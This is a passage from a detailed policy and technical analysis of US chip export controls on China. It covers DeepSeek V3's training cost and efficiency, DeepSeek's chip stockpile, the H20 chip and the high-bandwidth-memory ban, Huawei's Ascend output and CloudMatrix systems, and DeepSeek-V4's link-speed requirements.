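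The larger omission is the cost of the work DeepSeek did before the final run. Patel and colleagues compare the $6 million figure to quoting one item from a product's list of parts as the price of the whole product. They write that multi-head latent attention, the method V3 uses to shrink its KV cache, took a team several months and many chip-hours to develop. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of buying chips and running data centres.

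Later evidence gives some idea of how much the experiments add. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their spending before going public. The final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the research computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages have wide error margins and cover about a year's models at each company.

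DeepSeek may also have saved money by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and gets some of its abilities without paying for the original research. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, partly because DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. Such answers are weak evidence on their own, because a model can pick them up from AI-written text on the web, as Denain and Wu point out about a Z.ai model that called itself Claude. If distillation did play a large part, V3's cost is better evidence of what a company must spend to follow other developers than of what it would have to spend to lead them.

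R1's low price is weaker evidence of efficiency than the training cost. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large profit margin. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year, with or without export controls. RAND uses an estimate that the computing needed halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold drop each year. Amodei guesses fourfold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives about threefold for the first and largest stage of training. Amodei, RAND and CSIS all say V3 was roughly in line with this trend.

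Amodei's calculation starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before the essay. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper to train by then. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by what Amodei calls a generous factor of two, so a saving of about eight times would have been normal. But V3 was only 7 to 10 months newer than Sonnet, and the normal saving over that gap is about four to six times. The actual saving of four to nine times fits both figures. However, outsiders can't check Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two is a competitor's judgement.

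The answer also depends on which older model serves as the baseline.

| Baseline | Time before V3 | V3's saving | Normal saving at 3 to 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 21 months | About 6 times | 7 to 11 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 7 to 10 months | About 4 to 9 times | 4 to 6 times, with Amodei's factor of two |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 5 months | About 10 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times |

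V3's savings are measured in FLOP against GPT-4 and Llama, and in dollars against Sonnet. The figure for GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate. V3 is clearly better than GPT-4, so the first row understates V3's saving.

Compared with Llama, the best-known open model of the time, V3 was far ahead of the trend. It was ten times as efficient, mainly because it used a mixture-of-experts design and Llama is a dense model. This comparison doesn't show that V3 was more efficient than the private work of the leading American companies. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind them.

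The normal rate for a company that is catching up may also be much faster than fourfold. A LessWrong post from December 2025, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, finds that the least computing anyone had needed to reach a given benchmark score fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The rate varies widely between score levels, and the post's author personally forecasts 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. One commenter suspected that Llama and Grok 3, which both used a lot of computing, were driving the result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16. If the true rate is anywhere near that, V3's saving over Sonnet was unremarkable for a follower, who can copy published methods and train on other models' outputs.

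So V3 was probably on the trend, or somewhat ahead of it. Defenders of the controls usually cite this, but it also supports the critics, because American companies with far more chips had set that trend and DeepSeek kept up with it on hardware that BIS had meant to be inferior.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

If DeepSeek secretly had as many chips as its American rivals, its success would be little evidence of what a lab can do when chips are scarce. The widely quoted figure for its stock was 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20.

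People disagreed about which Hopper chips these were. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, spoke of 50,000 H100s. Amodei did too at first, then corrected this to a mixture. In a post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang mentioned a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. Thompson guessed that Wang got the number from a November 2024 tweet in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote only "Hopper". These versions may well have a single origin, so they don't confirm one another.

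Patel and colleagues estimated that there were about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up the rest, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. CSIS reports the SemiAnalysis estimate as 30,000 H20s and adds 10,000 older A100s. The mixture matters a great deal because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H800 or H100.

| Chip | Estimated number | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
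|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

Amodei used the 50,000 figure to argue that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the big American companies and therefore "not substantially more resource-constrained". His comparison counts an H20 as equal to an H100. Measured by computing speed, the gap was closer to a factor of four or five, though H20s are more useful for serving users than the table suggests.

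All of this rests on anonymous industry sources. *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy*, a February 2025 report from NSDPI at the University of Virginia, calls the 50,000 figure unsubstantiated. Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek had many H20s on order, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived yet. The claim about H100s is the most doubtful, because DeepSeek could only have got them illegally, and Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

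The A100s are better documented. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022, before the export controls, when only four other Chinese companies had that many. Together with the 2,048 H800s in V3's cluster, they are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. DeepSeek was well supplied for a Chinese company and could experiment on far more hardware than the final training run needed. It is still unclear how close its supply came to that of American companies.

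### Which rule V3 tested

V3 is evidence only about the 2022 rule, which allowed H800 exports to China. Even Brookings' strongest points about scarcity therefore concern a rule that BIS had already replaced.

RAND argues that if BIS had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at computing than H800s. Finishing in the same 54 days would have taken about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s, assuming the same utilisation, and a cluster that size is harder to run well. But if DeepSeek really had 30,000 H20s, it could still have trained V3, and earlier action by BIS would have made the model more expensive without preventing it.

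Heim and Huang argue more broadly that export controls take effect with a delay. In early 2025, Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled before the restrictions, so the controls would only really be tested when those data centres had to be expanded or replaced. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Nvidia had only just begun shipping Blackwell, the generation after the H100, so Chinese companies had not yet missed much.

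This is a good explanation of V3, but defenders of the controls can use it to explain any outcome. They can credit the controls if Chinese models are poor, and say the chips arrived before the controls or were smuggled if the models are good. The argument is testable only if defenders give a date by which the old stock no longer helps. Two to three years from October 2023 would be late 2025 to late 2026, and good Chinese models after that are harder to attribute to a delay in the controls' effect. Smuggling is a poor excuse, since a rule that smugglers can easily evade is weak. CSIS cites reporting on eight smuggling networks that had each handled more than $100 million in sales to China.

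### The comparison nobody could make

Among the critics, Brookings compares DeepSeek with American laboratories that had more chips. That comparison cannot show that the controls sped China up, because nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have done without them. A company can respond to a shortage with clever engineering and still end up behind where it would have been with more chips.

CSIS thinks China might have been ahead without the controls, because its companies had been spending nearly as much as American companies on data centres and filing more AI patents. This is also a guess, and patents are a poor guide to who will build the best model.

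RAND's more direct reply is that scarcity also limits experiments, and so limits how many new methods a laboratory can find. It adds that if less computing power led to better research, startups with few chips would lead the field. But Brookings claims only that a shortage can push engineers towards efficiency, which can be true even if the shortage hurts them overall. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that scarcity had this effect on DeepSeek, but points out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 per cent of their computing power.

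Research on new methods may also need less computing than RAND implies. Barnett (2025) estimated the computing behind 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and V3, and concluded that a cap on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that took significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. A shortage that DeepSeek could tolerate in 2023 might therefore hurt it more later.

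### Liang Wenfeng's complaint

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave defenders of the export controls some of their best evidence. In a July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." CSIS, RAND, Heim and Huang, and the Foundation for American Innovation all cite this interview.

Liang had little to gain in Washington by saying so, since the remark gives American officials a reason to keep the controls. The interview was for a Chinese audience, though, and a shortage of chips makes a company's results look more impressive. It is reasonable to believe that the shortage kept DeepSeek from doing all it wanted. But Liang spoke five months before V3 came out, and the remark doesn't show how much better DeepSeek's models would have been with more chips.

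Liang also said that DeepSeek needed up to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS, probably mistakenly, reads this as the penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100. In Heim and Huang's fuller quotation, half of the disadvantage comes from data efficiency, because DeepSeek needed twice as much training data, and the quoted words don't mention the H800. A fourfold chip penalty is also very unlikely because it would mean that the V3 run would have reached nearly 80 per cent of the 8-bit peak on H100s. On this reading, Liang's estimate is mostly about methods and data, where DeepSeek could catch up without buying anything.

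Better evidence of a shortage comes from the weeks after R1's release, when DeepSeek had widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it lacked the chips to serve everyone. This fits Heim and Huang's view that the controls would limit large-scale use of AI more than any single training run. They estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power to serve users.

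The defenders' arguments are in tension. Amodei's depends on DeepSeek having had plenty of chips, which would make its success unsurprising, while the others cite Liang to show that it had too few. CSIS reconciles the two by attributing DeepSeek's success to flaws in the first rule and its difficulties to the controls that worked. This is plausible, but it means that DeepSeek's successes and its difficulties both count in favour of export controls.

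### Predictions from early 2025

Several of the authors made forecasts that are specific enough to check.

| Source | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Several companies could match o1 only because this kind of training was new, and that would soon end | Chinese reasoning models that stay close behind the American ones |
| Amodei | Well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips by 2026–27 | Millions of comparable chips in China despite good enforcement |
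| Foundation for American Innovation | The US lead in AI hardware will grow as Chinese stockpiles age | A stable or shrinking ratio of aggregate compute |
| Heim and Huang | The controls will limit the number of users China's AI companies can serve | Plentiful and cheap service from Chinese companies |
| CSIS | The US lead will be no more than a year or two, even with very strict controls | A longer lead |
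| CSIS | China will have millions of Huawei's Ascend chips within a year or two | A much smaller number |
| Stratechery | Methods for coping with weaker Nvidia chips will also help on Huawei's | Large losses when developers move them to Huawei's chips |

Brookings's claims are harder to test because it did not say when China would have leading chips of its own, and its central claim concerns a China without export controls. The closest available test is whether Chinese laboratories kept producing important new methods as the restrictions tightened, and whether those methods addressed whatever BIS had restricted.

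The defenders also agreed that BIS should next stop sales of the H20, which were still legal. Amodei, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted this. RAND argued that reasoning models like R1 write long chains of text before they answer, so companies would need more computing power to serve users, and the H20's fast memory made it very good for that work.

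## The H20 and the ban on high-bandwidth memory

In its 2023 rule, BIS limited a chip's computing speed but not its memory, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a seventh of the H100's 989 trillion. But it has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Nvidia also restored the 900 GB/s NVLink that it had slowed for the H800, since BIS had stopped counting link speed.

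An H100 has five stacks of HBM, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The H20 adds a sixth stack of the same kind, which raises capacity from 80 gigabytes to 96 and bandwidth from 3.35 terabytes per second to 4.0. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* reported that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month.

### Why the slower chip generated text faster

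To generate a token for one user, a chip does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every parameter it reads. At two bytes per parameter, that is one operation per byte. If 20 users share the chip, it does 20 operations per byte, because it reads each parameter once for all of them.

The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (989 ÷ 3.35), and the H20 can do 37 (148 ÷ 4.0). With fewer than 37 users, both chips finish their arithmetic early and wait for memory, so their speed depends only on bandwidth and the H20 is 19 per cent faster (4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19).

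Published figures are close to this. SemiAnalysis put the advantage at over 20 per cent. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports 20 per cent more tokens per second at peak, and a 25 per cent shorter wait between tokens when few users share the chip. Bandwidth alone would shorten the wait by 16 per cent, so something else must account for the rest.

The H20's larger memory can matter even more than its higher bandwidth. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, which leaves 20 gigabytes for users' KV caches on an H100 and 36 on an H20. If each user's cache takes 2 gigabytes, the H100 has room for 10 users and the H20 for 18. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory, so the H100 generates roughly 420 tokens per second in total and the H20 roughly 750.

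The H20 is slower than the H100 when arithmetic is the bottleneck. With the same model and 100 users with only short texts, the H20 takes 41 milliseconds per token and the H100 takes 18. The H20 is also slow at prefill, the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, because the chip handles all the prompt's tokens together and does thousands of operations for each byte it reads from memory. At peak speed, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes the H100 about 0.6 seconds and the H20 about 4 seconds.

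DeepSeek's compressed cache also suits the H20 less well than one might expect. All 128 of V3's attention heads calculate with the same few stored numbers, which takes about 240 operations per byte. An H100 can just about keep up with that, but an H20 can't. An operator can divide the heads among several chips, but each chip then needs its own copy of the cache, which loses part of the memory saving.

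The H20 is a poor chip for training, but training and serving have become harder to separate since reasoning models arrived. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, point out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, is spent generating the model's answers. The H20 is strongest at this kind of work. IFP similarly argued that the controls had not kept pace with the growing importance of running models.

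### The licence requirement and its reversal

BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. That summer the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again and arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from them, according to a commentary from the Asia Society. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying China would not otherwise resume exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. They expected Nvidia to sell at least several hundred thousand chips from existing stock.

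The Chinese government then pressed its technology companies not to buy H20s. Patel and colleagues thought the companies still wanted the chips. They suspected that officials were either making a mistake, which they would correct when Huawei ran out of HBM, or bargaining for a better Nvidia chip. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for the H200, which outperforms the H20 in both arithmetic and memory. But the pressure on Chinese buyers continued, so it was probably more than a bargaining tactic. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the government encouraging a boycott of US chips "unless absolutely necessary" even after Washington had approved the H200.

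### How BIS defined high-bandwidth memory

BIS announced its ban on HBM sales on 2 December 2024 and gave sellers until 31 December to comply. BIS wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it wanted to slow China's attempts to make its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

The limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre applies to a stack's memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area. Each stack in an H100 delivers 670 GB/s and measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, a density of about 5.5. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let manufacturers sell a larger number of smaller stacks. The rule also covers stacks that don't follow the industry's HBM standard.

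The leading HBM makers are Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the ban covers stacks made abroad under a rule that extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign products made with American technology. A narrow exception, BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, lets a seller ship stacks with a density below 3.3 directly to a packaging plant if the finished chip stays under the limits for AI chips. Huawei's Ascend chips exceed those limits.

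BIS also made it harder for China to produce HBM itself. It already restricted equipment for making advanced memory, but defined "advanced" by the width of the features on the chip, and a manufacturer could get around the restriction by stacking ordinary memory. The new definition is based on the amount of memory per square millimetre of a stack, so it includes HBM.

The ban does not apply to HBM inside a finished chip whose main function is processing. BIS reasoned that its limits on AI chips already restricted such products. This was wrong for the H20, because those limits did not cover memory. Until April 2025, Nvidia could send China six stacks of HBM attached to an H20, even though Samsung could not send six stacks by themselves.

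### From stacks to chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 16. The supply of stacks therefore sets a ceiling on the number of chips:

finished chips = stacks × share that survives packaging ÷ stacks per chip

Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight, so that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if none fail in packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks in the month between the rule's announcement and the deadline for compliance, enough for 875,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make only 805,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, so by allowing that month, BIS delayed the effect of its own rule by about a year.

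In 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of this was left, assuming that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of chips survive packaging.

| Huawei's stockpile | Stacks of 16 GB |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
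| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei had received 90 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had 4.1 million left, almost 50 per cent more.

A shortage of HBM, rather than processors, limited Huawei's production of AI chips. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was expanding. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, they expected it to make about 300,000. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that HBM was the bottleneck. According to Patel and colleagues, its negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more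 access to TSMC or to advanced chipmaking machines.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Only a small share of them use Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
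| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figure for the 910C is higher than 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough stockpiled stacks for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. It derives them from the unexplained revenue of suspected sellers, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. If buyers paid several times that, the same revenue would mean proportionally fewer stacks.

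Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were about right on the number of chips with Chinese HBM. Their total was too low mainly because they had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale, and Huawei used such memory in half its chips.

Those chips are the 950PRs. According to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), Huawei describes the memory in both versions of the 950 as its own HBM, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but has not revealed who makes it. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produced LPDDR in volume. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR's memory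 bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, although both chips have 128 gigabytes of memory.

Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage that reads the prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic and little bandwidth. The 950PR is almost the opposite of the H20, because with 8-bit numbers it can do 625 operations for every byte it reads, compared with 74 for the H20. The 950DT, intended for generating the answer, has the same processor but reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second. An operator can use the two versions together, so that the scarce HBM is used only for generation, where it helps most.

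The 1.5 million chips have the computing speed of about 880,000 H100s, which Epoch AI puts at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year. Even that figure includes the last of the stockpile, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up in 2026. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM amount to about half a per cent of Nvidia's output.

### Chinese HBM

After the stockpile runs out, Huawei depends mostly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In 2025 CXMT sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation used in the H100. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* cited analysts who placed CXMT three to four years behind the leading manufacturers. In 2026 CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division are testing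 the HBM3E, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E works, and that the company plans to start production anyway because memory is so scarce. Stacking makes high yields difficult, since one bad layer or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers had an 85 per cent chance of working, only 27 per cent of stacks would work. Small improvements in each layer also compound, so at 95 per cent per layer, 66 per cent of stacks would work and CXMT would get more than twice the output from the same machines.

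CXMT is also adding capacity. Epoch AI uses estimates that the number of silicon wafers the company starts each month for HBM will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM at first and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

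Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of chips using Chinese HBM would reach only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to about 9 times. The ban on HBM would then matter less, and the controls on the machines that make fast processors would matter more. Huawei's output would still be only 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory bandwidth, which is a fairer measure for generating text.

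Even large-scale smuggling of HBM would leave Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smuggling in 2028 as from Chinese makers, its output would rise to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI finds implausible.

### What Chinese buyers pay

Chip prices are evidence of an HBM shortage, and this evidence doesn't depend on a production model. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei and Cambricon had sharply raised their prices because of the cost of HBM. TrendForce gives the details.

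| Chip | Earlier price (RMB) | Price in September 2026 (RMB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | About 170,000 to 210,000 two months before | Over 250,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 at the start of 2026 | Over 80,000 |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 at the start of 2026 | Over 110,000 |

The 950DT costs three times as much as the 950PR, although they have the same processor. Most of the difference is presumably the price of HBM, for which Chinese buyers pay several times as much as buyers elsewhere. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000, apparently for one stack. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, nearly half the price of the card. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

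The higher prices also weaken one of Huawei's more favourable comparisons with Nvidia, memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, and at that price it would match Nvidia's B300. At 250,000 RMB, or roughly $35,000, it offers a little over half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

Buyers are taking the chips anyway. The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, according to Amanda Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

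According to the Asia Society commentary, supporters of selling H20s to China say that Nvidia's chips keep Chinese developers on American software and take business away from Huawei. But if Huawei sells every chip for which it can find memory, H20 sales take little business from it. They add to China's total computing power and, as the Asia Society warns, may free some of Huawei's Ascend chips for export.

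CSIS disagrees about the longer term, arguing that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which decades of government pressure had failed to do. One of its examples is an Alibaba chip said to be comparable to the H20. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of them. CSIS is probably right that the controls created loyal customers for Chinese chips. However, its main measure for AI chips is a projection that Chinese companies' share of their home market will rise to 50 per cent in 2026, and that share would rise even if they made no more chips, as long as Nvidia sold fewer. While HBM is scarce, more customers mostly mean higher prices. Those customers will help Huawei more once CXMT can supply the memory, because their spending funds better chips and their developers help improve Huawei's software.

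### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has had more success with links between chips than with memory. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical fibres between racks. Each chip can send 400 GB/s to any of the others, even when all of them are sending at once. Nvidia's NVL72 offers 900 GB/s per chip but connects only 72.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit from a large group of fast links. DeepSeek had to spread V3's experts over eight servers joined by InfiniBand at 50 GB/s per chip. In a CloudMatrix, each of the 256 experts in a layer could have its own chip, with tokens travelling between chips at eight times that speed. The calculation that gave a ceiling of 67 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek's H800s gives about 540 for the CloudMatrix and 1,200 for Nvidia's NVL72. Actual speeds are lower for all three, but in this respect Huawei's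 system is much closer to Nvidia's than a comparison of single chips would suggest.

Huawei's CloudMatrix has about 1.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's NVL72 but uses roughly four times the power, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, so each operation takes more than twice as much energy. Huawei's Eric Xu has acknowledged that single Ascend chips can't match Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by connecting more of them, and IEEE ComSoc names power consumption as the weakness of that approach. No export control limits China's electricity, so Huawei's customers can run these systems if they can afford the extra power.

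Huawei has solved much of its link problem with the CloudMatrix, but the memory shortage is harder to overcome because the design uses more of the banned high-bandwidth memory. With eight stacks per chip, a CloudMatrix contains 3,072 stacks, compared with 576 in Nvidia's NVL72. It needs about three times as many stacks for the same computing speed, though each of Nvidia's holds more.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but traffic between distant ones passes through shared parts of the network that may be congested. Epoch AI says Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows real work. The 950DT chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 of these systems.

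Software is also a problem. Thompson had expected DeepSeek's methods for coping with weaker Nvidia chips to help on Huawei's too. Epoch AI writes that when DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. This shows that efficient methods don't transfer automatically to a different chip, though it is only one failure, and it involved immature software that Huawei can fix without anyone's permission.

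### Saving memory and making chips

Software can reduce the memory a model needs. V3's compressed KV cache does this, and DeepSeek designed V3's successor, V4, largely for the same purpose. Each finished Ascend can then serve more users.

But better software doesn't increase the number of 910Cs that can be made, because each one needs eight stacks of HBM whichever model it runs. Patel and colleagues estimate that the lack of HBM would cut production of 910Cs in 2026 from 5 million to 300,000, a factor of about 17. A model that needed 17 times less memory might make up for this in serving, but not in training, which depends more on arithmetic. Nvidia's customers could also use the same model.

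Over several years, more efficient algorithms could affect how many chips Huawei can make, because chip designers decide how much memory to include according to what models need. If models came to need much less memory, Huawei could put fewer stacks on each chip and make more chips from the same supply. Epoch AI adds that better algorithms could make slower memory practical for more kinds of work, as it already is for prefill on the 950PR. Both changes would let Huawei make more chips, at least until SMIC could not make enough processors. But Huawei would first have to design and manufacture new chips, and its published plans up to 2029 include no further chips with slower memory.

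## DeepSeek-V4, a model built to need less memory and bandwidth

DeepSeek released V4, the successor to V3, on 24 April 2026, a year after BIS began requiring a licence for the H20. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The cheaper V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can handle texts of up to a million tokens, and DeepSeek designed them to do this with little memory and modest bandwidth between chips.

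V3's engineers worked around one slowed link on one chip. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a general rule for how much link speed a chip needs, so readers can check which restricted chips have enough.

### Experts in waves

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model like V3. When training V3, DeepSeek alternated between two batches of text so that the chips could compute on one while transferring data for the other. V4 can overlap computation and transfers within a single batch and a single layer.

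In each layer, a chip receives tokens for its experts, does the experts' arithmetic and sends the results back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, called waves. The chip starts calculating as soon as all the tokens for the first wave have arrived, while the tokens for the second wave are arriving. It then sends back the first wave's results while it works on the second.

Suppose a chip holds six experts, and each needs 1 millisecond to receive its tokens, 4 to calculate and 2 to return the results. If the stages run one after another, the layer takes 42 milliseconds. Treating each expert as its own wave cuts that to 27, because the chip can calculate during every transfer except the first arrival and the last return.

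DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.50 to 1.73 times when serving users, compared with good software that doesn't merge the stages this way. With very small batches, which are common in reinforcement learning, the speed-up reached 1.96 times. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, but the program it published is for Nvidia's.

### How much link speed is enough

Whether waves can hide all the transfers depends on how much arithmetic a chip gets to do for each byte it exchanges.

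An expert consists of three tables of h × d parameters each, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token (7,168 in V4-Pro) and d is the width of the expert (3,072). Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so processing one token in one expert takes 6hd operations. The token arrives as h one-byte numbers and returns as h two-byte numbers, so 3h bytes are transferred in total.

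operations per byte = 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144

If the chip does C operations per second and the link carries B bytes per second, the arithmetic takes 6hd ÷ C seconds and the transfer takes 3h ÷ B. The transfer fits inside the arithmetic if

C ÷ B ≤ 2d

Each GB/s of link speed is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s). The length h cancels out, so this ratio depends only on the width of the experts. A wider expert gives the chip more computation to do for the same amount of data delivered.

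B is the speed in one direction, which is half the total that Nvidia usually advertises. DeepSeek doesn't say this, but it follows from the amount of traffic. For each token that a chip processes for other chips, it receives h bytes and sends back 2h. For each of its own tokens that an expert on another chip processes, it sends h bytes and receives 2h. If the work is spread evenly, the chip therefore sends 3h bytes and receives 3h bytes for each token it processes.

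The H800 can do 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so it would need 322 GB/s in each direction. Its slowed NVLink provides 200 GB/s and its InfiniBand card provides 50 GB/s. V3's experts are only 2,048 wide, which lowers the limit to 4,096 operations per byte, so the H800 would need 483 GB/s to run them. The table applies both limits to other chips, assuming each H20 has the same InfiniBand card as the H800.

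| Chip and link | Speed in one direction | Computing covered with V3's experts | Computing covered with V4-Pro's experts | Chip's 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, InfiniBand | 50 GB/s | 205 TFLOP/s | 307 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
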